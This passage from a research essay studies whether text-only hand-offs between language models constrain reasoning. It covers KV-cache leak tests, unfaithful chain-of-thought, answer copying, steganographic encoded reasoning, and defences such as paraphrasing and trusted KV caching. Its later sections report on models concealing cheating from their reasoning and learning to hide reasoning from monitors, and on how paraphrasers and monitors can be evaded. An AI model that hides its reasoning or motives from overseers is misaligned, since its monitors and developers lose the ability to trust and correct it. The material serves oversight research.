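5. Repeat both runs with the writer's cache deliberately kept, to confirm that the test can detect a leak.

The runs must not share a cache. If the software stores cache entries for the text during the first run and reuses them in the second, the answerer gets states from the first question both times. The answers then agree, and the test misses the leak. In vLLM, the experimenter can prevent this by using one cache salt for both calls in a run and a new salt for the next run. This still allows reuse within a run, which the test is meant to detect.

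Li ran a related experiment in which the old value could survive only in the cache. A policy allowed the model to cancel an order only if its status was "pending", and the status then changed to "shipped". Li compared partly updated caches with a clean run, on a scale where 0 means the model decided as it had under the old status and 1 means it decided as in the clean run. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score was −0.028 when Li recomputed only the cache entries for the status itself, and 1 when Li also recomputed everything after it.

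Across three models, transplanting the states of the eight most influential later tokens recovered 74% to 79% of the change in the decision, while transplanting those of eight random tokens recovered at most 3.5%. A system that recomputes only some of a passage's entries may therefore miss the few that account for most of the effect.

### Plant random digits

The third test needs no access to the weights or the cache:

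1. Draw five random digits and add them to the withheld material, for example as "The reference code is 40718."
2. Pass on a text prepared before drawing the digits, so that its words can't depend on them.
3. Ask the answerer for the code, and require a guess of five digits.
4. Compare the guess with the code one position at a time.

With 200 runs, this gives 1,000 guesses. If nothing leaks, each guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the standard error is

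√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

By chance, the answerer should get about 100 digits right, even if it says "12345" every time, because the planted digits are random. It would get 119 or more right by chance in only about 3% of experiments.

With 119 as the threshold, the test would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a small leak that raised the true rate to 11%. The rate would have to reach about 12.7% for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a rate of 11% that reliably would take about 7,200 guesses, or 1,450 runs.

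Counting complete codes also helps. Suppose the whole code leaks in 1% of runs. Over 200 runs, that adds only about nine correct digits, usually too few to detect by counting digits. But the chance of at least one complete match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, compared with 0.2% if nothing leaks. If the service reports probabilities, the experimenter can also check whether the planted digit gets a higher probability than the other nine. This could reveal an influence too weak to change the answerer's first choice.

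*AbridgeKV* shows that planted digits can reveal information in stored states. The experiment inserted a four-digit value into a model's solutions to AIME problems, then asked for the value after one to eight further rounds of compression. By then, only the pause tokens' cache entries remained from the original passage. The model's most likely next tokens were the correct four digits in 73% of 372 cases, compared with 98% when it kept the full cache. The model was trained to store useful content in those entries, so an unintended leak could be much harder to detect.

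### Information that questions don't bring out

The answerer's states may contain the digits even if the answerer can't produce them. It may be unable to put the stored information into words, or it may need a different cue. A trained probe may find the digits when a direct question doesn't. Kontonis and colleagues needed such a probe to read their planted passcode.

The states can also affect the answer without revealing the digits. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted a passage's entries from Qwen3-8B's cache but kept all the later ones, which the model had computed while the passage was in context. In one test, the context gave two numbers for the same key, and the team deleted the first. When the model made a mistake, it often gave the remaining number together with others that matched neither, so a search of those answers for the deleted digits would have found nothing.

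In another test, the deleted passage contained an instruction to choose a particular wrong tool. The model chose a wrong tool in 72 of 100 cases, and in 53 of them it chose the one named in the deleted passage. When the team also recomputed the first 15% of the later entries, the model still chose the named tool in 44 cases. General damage to the cache could explain the stray numbers in the first test, but damage alone wouldn't explain why the model chose the named tool so often.

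The states may also hold a conclusion without the facts behind it. Li kept the order's status the same in two runs and changed one word of the policy, which reversed the correct decision. Transplanting the later states from one run into the other carried over the whole change in the decision. An experimenter who asked only for the status would have missed this.

A variant of the digit test can look for such conclusions. The withheld material could include a rule that an even code means "approve" and an odd one means "reject", and the answerer would have to choose one. Each run gives only one answer, which has a 50% chance of being right by chance, so accuracy over 200 runs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. This version would need more runs to detect a small leak, but it could reveal a stored decision even if the answerer couldn't recall any digits.

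## Once only text gets through, does the written reasoning explain the answer?

If a system passes the replay, swap and planted-digit tests, we have good evidence that the withheld material affects the answer only through the text.

When only text gets through, the writer can influence the answer only through that text, but this doesn't show why the writer produced it or how the answerer used it. A model can write a persuasive argument and never mention its reason for writing it. The answerer can copy a result and ignore the steps before it, or respond to a meaning that a human reader would miss.

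### A hint that never appears in the text

Suppose the question is "Which city lies further north, (A) Venice or (B) New York?", and the user adds, "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The writer produces this text:

"We have to decide which lies further north, (A) Venice or (B) New York. New York has cold, snowy winters, while Venice has a mild climate. Colder winters suggest a higher latitude, so New York is further north."

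A clean answerer reads only this text and picks B, which is wrong, since Venice is at about 45° north and New York at about 41°. The answerer received neither the hint nor any of the writer's states, so the side channel is closed. The climate argument explains why the answerer chose B. But the writer made that argument because of the professor's opinion, and the text doesn't mention the professor.

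Causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect by the route it takes, makes this precise. Let *p*(*h*, *c*) be the probability of B when the answerer reads the text *c*, with the hint in its prompt (*h* = 1) or without it (*h* = 0). Let *C*₁ be a text written with the hint in view and *C*₀ one written without it. Then

direct effect = E[*p*(1, *C*₀)] − E[*p*(0, *C*₀)],

indirect effect = E[*p*(0, *C*₁)] − E[*p*(0, *C*₀)].

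If the answerer never receives the hint and nothing leaks, the hint can affect the answer only through the text, so its direct effect is zero. Suppose the writer argues for B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 with it, and the answerer always follows the text. The indirect effect is then 30 percentage points, but it can't be seen in any single text. About 20 of the 50 texts might have argued for B anyway, and they may look just like the other 30.

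*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. The model answered each MMLU question 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong option and 100 times without. The team kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked by hand a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the reasoning text cut off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and let the model continue 100 times from each cut.

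The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and reconsider. Across all their texts, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

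The transplant is a token bottleneck for the hint but not for the question, which the model still has. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies the same method to medical questions and relies on the same inference that, if the prompt no longer contains the cue, only the text can carry its influence. The rising rates are weaker evidence of where that influence came from, because any text that contains an argument for B should push the model towards B, even if no hint prompted it. The evidence that the hint mattered comes from comparing the runs with and without it.

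Such comparisons can also expose influences that nobody planted. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, changing only the name on each CV. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each CV and name, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Calling the candidate overqualified, for example, strongly favoured rejection. The ethnicity and gender implied by the name affected which points the model raised. Each point might look like an ordinary reason for the decision, so a reader would need many texts to notice the pattern.

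Researchers disagree about whether to call such reasoning unfaithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning can mislead as an explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. In its experiments, such reasoning still had a significant causal effect on the answer, making the hinted option more likely and the others less likely. The two positions partly concern different questions. The argument about winters did lead the answerer to B, but someone who wants to know what would have changed the answer also needs to know about the professor.

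Monitoring for dangerous plans doesn't require the written reasoning to explain the answer fully. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, argues that developers need to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without using its written reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning the model does write. On this view, an omitted hint about Venice is harmless, but an omitted motive matters more if it leads the model to favour a harmful action that it can justify with innocent-looking reasons.

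### Copying the answer

If the writer ends with "so the answer is (B)", the answerer can repeat the letter without following the argument. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) found that small models repeat numbers in the same way. The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K problems that the models had already solved. Liu gave each model the problem and an edited copy of the reasoning, then had it state the answer immediately.

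Changing the intermediate numbers in the reasoning but keeping the correct result made almost no difference to accuracy. Qwen stayed at 100%, Llama went from 99.6% to 99.1%, and Gemma went from 60.4% to 58.0%. The table shows what happened when the correct result was missing.

| Reasoning the model received | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, with a wrong number in place of the result | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
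| Correct steps, cut off before the result | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a closing sentence without a number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

Qwen could finish about 40% of the problems from the correct steps, but when a wrong result followed those steps, it copied the wrong number 92% of the time. Most of the problems that it and the other models could finish needed only one more operation. The models also copied when they wrote freely, and even their wrong answers matched the last number in the reasoning more than 90% of the time.

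The words around the number mattered too. In a separate test, Qwen and Llama copied a wrong number 88% to 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", but only 21% to 34% of the time when it followed "Note:".

Larger models copied inserted wrong numbers less often. Qwen2.5 7B did so 9.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the number. Liu calls these results preliminary because they cover only two models. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters still copied in 71% of cases, so training a model to reason does not necessarily prevent copying.

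These models all had the question available, and Liu makes no claim about how they computed the result while writing. The written steps may well have been essential at that stage. But in a text-only hand-off, copying the result means that the bottleneck comes too late, because the writer worked out its final number with the question and all its hidden states available and could have bypassed the written steps through either. Cutting the result from the text moves the bottleneck earlier, but lowers accuracy if the answerer can't finish the work.

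### Text that means more to the model than to a reader

In Markovian training and in most restarts, the writer and the answerer have the same weights. So if training gives a phrase a special meaning, the model can both write and understand it. This is encoded reasoning, and it fully satisfies the token bottleneck.

Schulz distinguishes three forms by whether a reader would notice something they don't understand, and whether they would understand it if the model explained it. In linguistic drift, such as private shorthand, the reader would notice it and would understand the explanation. In steganography, the text looks ordinary and the reader notices nothing. In alien reasoning, the model uses concepts that people could not follow even with an explanation. Schulz notes that evaluators had already found OpenAI's o3 using familiar words in non-standard ways.

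*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to hide information in ordinary phrases. Reasoning in such a code is harder, because the model has to calculate the next step and disguise it at the same time. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that nobody has yet observed encoded reasoning of this kind in a production model. It suggests that current training may not reward hiding, that models may have too little control over their reasoning, or that the skill may be hard to learn.

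*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) prompted 34 models to disguise their reasoning. The current frontier models could not sustain this, and they performed better with meaningless filler than with hidden reasoning. This is encouraging, but prompting may not reveal what a model could learn through training.

Hiding a result in a hand-off is also easier than what these tests require. The writer could work out the result in its hidden states and then disguise it in the text, which requires hiding a message but not reasoning in code. The depth limit still applies, so the writer could secretly pass on only results that it can reach without writing intermediate steps. For long calculations, it would have to reason in code, writing steps that a reader can't follow.

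### An answerer that can redo the work

If the model that answers also sees the question, it may work out the answer again on its own. The written reasoning then explains little about that answer, even if the reasoning is correct and readable.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) alters a model's reasoning, for example by shuffling its tokens, and then has the model answer in a single pass over the question and the altered text. It also records whether the correct answer still appears word for word in that text, because a model might copy the answer from the shuffled tokens. If the answer is absent and the model is still right, it may have redone the problem. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the altered text would show how much the text added.

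Hiding the question removes this possibility only if the text doesn't restate the question. An answerer can also give a habitual answer regardless of the reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* describes a hypothetical model that answers yes to any question about prime numbers, even after reasoning that lists 6 as a prime. A mention of primes in the text would be enough for such a model to give its usual answer.

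Schulz draws on a distinction by Emmons and colleagues between reasoning that a model needs to reach the answer and reasoning that only accompanies it. In Emmons and colleagues' tests, models reported their steps faithfully when they needed those steps to reach the answer. The written steps are therefore more likely to have contributed to the answer on a hard problem than on an easy one, but only for models that haven't learned to encode their steps.

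### Changing the reader, the wording or the length

One remedy for encoded reasoning is to have a different model read the text, which makes a code useless if only a model with the writer's weights can interpret it. The tests support this remedy, since reasoning helped other models in them, but two models can learn the same code if a developer trains them together. Freezing the reader prevents it from learning a new code but also keeps it from improving.

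Incremental steering uses a frozen model as the reader during training. The model being trained starts the reasoning, and the frozen model takes over at a random point. The update affects only the last step before the switch, so training favors steps that help the frozen model. Schulz credits the idea to Caleb Biddulph and said in October 2025 that it had not yet been implemented.

Splitting the work into isolated subtasks also makes hidden codes harder to use. The model has to put each hidden message in text that reaches the subtask that needs it, while keeping the visible request sensible.

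Paraphrasing rewords the text before the answerer reads it. Researchers have tested it more thoroughly than the other remedies, with mixed results. Some early studies found it effective, but Schulz cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which two models learned to communicate despite a paraphraser when trained specifically to get past it. Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only afterwards, so the model can't adapt to it. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model probably wasn't relying on exact wording.

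*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) criticises a related check that Anthropic used when evaluating Claude Opus 4.6. The check trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases. If both do equally well on new problems, any hidden code was presumably unimportant, but they would also do equally well if the code survived paraphrasing. The paper argues that paraphrasing by a language model can't reliably remove every type of code. A paraphraser has to preserve what the text is about, so it can't remove a signal that depends on which points the writer chose to make.

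A limit on length leaves less room for hidden information, but a short answer can still fit. Schulz also warns that penalising length could push models towards shorthand that people can't read. A fixed maximum may be safer than a reward for every token saved, because shortening text that is already well under the maximum brings no extra reward.

None of these remedies would help with the hint about New York. A different model would find the argument about winters just as persuasive, a paraphraser would preserve it, and it is only a few sentences long. Developers can prevent this kind of influence by hiding the hint from the writer, much as isolating subquestions reduced the effect of a user's suggestion.

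### Mind, Mask and Paraphraser

Kokotajlo's proposal, as Schulz describes it, combines a separate answerer with paraphrasing:

1. The Mind reads the question and writes the reasoning.
2. The Paraphraser, which stays frozen, writes several versions of that reasoning.
3. The Mask reads the question and one of these versions, and writes the answer.
4. Training updates the Mind and the Mask according to the quality of the answer.

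The design addresses a problem that Marks and colleagues call feedback spillover. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its answer mentions cheating. If the same weights also produce the reasoning, the model may stop mentioning cheating there too, even though it still cheats. In the proposal, the penalty changes the Mask's weights without directly changing how the Mind writes.

The separation isn't complete, because both networks learn from the same reward. If the Mask is more likely to mention cheating when the Mind discusses it openly in the reasoning, training will still discourage the Mind from discussing it. A developer could avoid this by training the Mind only on whether the task succeeded and applying style or content penalties only to the Mask.

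The Mask has the question, so the design isn't a token bottleneck for it. Withholding the question would create one, but the Mind would then have to write down every necessary detail and the Paraphraser would have to preserve them all, since a changed digit could ruin the answer. Schulz says Marks and colleagues have partially demonstrated the proposal.

### Trusted KV caching

Schulz's own proposal, trusted KV caching, runs a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning alongside the trained model. The trained model writes every token, and the frozen copy processes each one and computes its keys and values. The trained model then uses these in place of its own when it writes the next token.

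The cache entries at the *i*-th reasoning token still depend on the question *q* and the tokens *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ, but the frozen copy's weights *w*₀ take the place of the trained model's:

*K*(*w*₀, *q*, *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ).

Suppose reinforcement learning has led the model to use "harbour" to mean "try the second method". In an ordinary run, the model could compute this meaning when it processes the word and store it there for later tokens to use. The frozen copy was never trained on this code, so it stores only what "harbour" meant before training. The reasoning helps only if it produces useful states in the frozen copy, which favours text that the original model could interpret.

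But the cache entries still identify the word. The trained model could decode "harbour" again at each later position, if it can do so within a single pass. Although it can't store the decoded meaning in the cache, it can use that meaning to choose the next word it writes. Schulz therefore expects the method to make encoded reasoning harder without ruling it out. The method also depends on the original model not having a hidden code of its own.

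Trusted KV caching is meant to keep new meanings learned in training out of the stored states. It doesn't create a token bottleneck for the question. The frozen copy processes the question and any hint in it, so its cache entries can carry information about both.

The two models are identical when training begins, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy at first. Schulz argues that the trained model would then adapt to the frozen entries because it is never trained with any others. As its weights move away from the original, it might learn less than it would with its own cache. The frozen copy also adds computation, though it runs in parallel and needs no memory for training updates. Schulz reports no test of the method, so its benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

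### Does the bottleneck encourage plain language or hidden codes?

When only text gets through, training rewards any text that helps the answerer, whether or not people can read it. The argument for expecting plain language is that the answerer begins training with a far better understanding of ordinary explanations than of any new code. A clearer explanation helps immediately, while a code helps only once the writer and the answerer both know it. This argument is stronger if the answerer is frozen or is a different model from the writer. Models also have to keep using human language in their final answers, and Schulz suggests that maintaining a second language for reasoning would be inefficient.

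However, the reward doesn't require the text to stay readable. When the same weights write and read the text, one update can change both how the model writes a phrase and how it interprets it, so a code can develop gradually from slightly unusual wording. A tight token limit makes shorthand more useful. The small model in *InftyThink+* may have developed such conventions in its summaries, although its accuracy alone can't show this.

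A penalty on unusual wording, like the one Viteri and colleagues used, makes visible drift less likely. Schulz points out that the penalty may favour steganography over visible drift, because it doesn't detect a new meaning attached to an ordinary sentence.

However, the bottleneck itself creates little pressure to disguise reasoning, because it rewards text for being useful to the answerer and doesn't penalise text that looks suspicious. If training with the bottleneck alone did produce a code, it would probably look more like shorthand than innocent prose. A monitor that penalises suspicious reasoning does create pressure to disguise it, and Schulz cites experiments in which models trained against monitors learned to hide their reasoning. Developers who want readable text from a bottleneck therefore have a reason not to use a monitor's verdict as a reward in the same training run.

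A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, with the same length limit and penalty on wording, but hide the question from the answerer in only one. The experimenters would then remove the stated answers from the reasoning and give both sets to a frozen model that was not used in training. If hiding the question encourages plain language, the frozen model should gain more from the reasoning from that copy. If it encourages codes, the trained answerer's accuracy should keep rising while the frozen model's lags behind.
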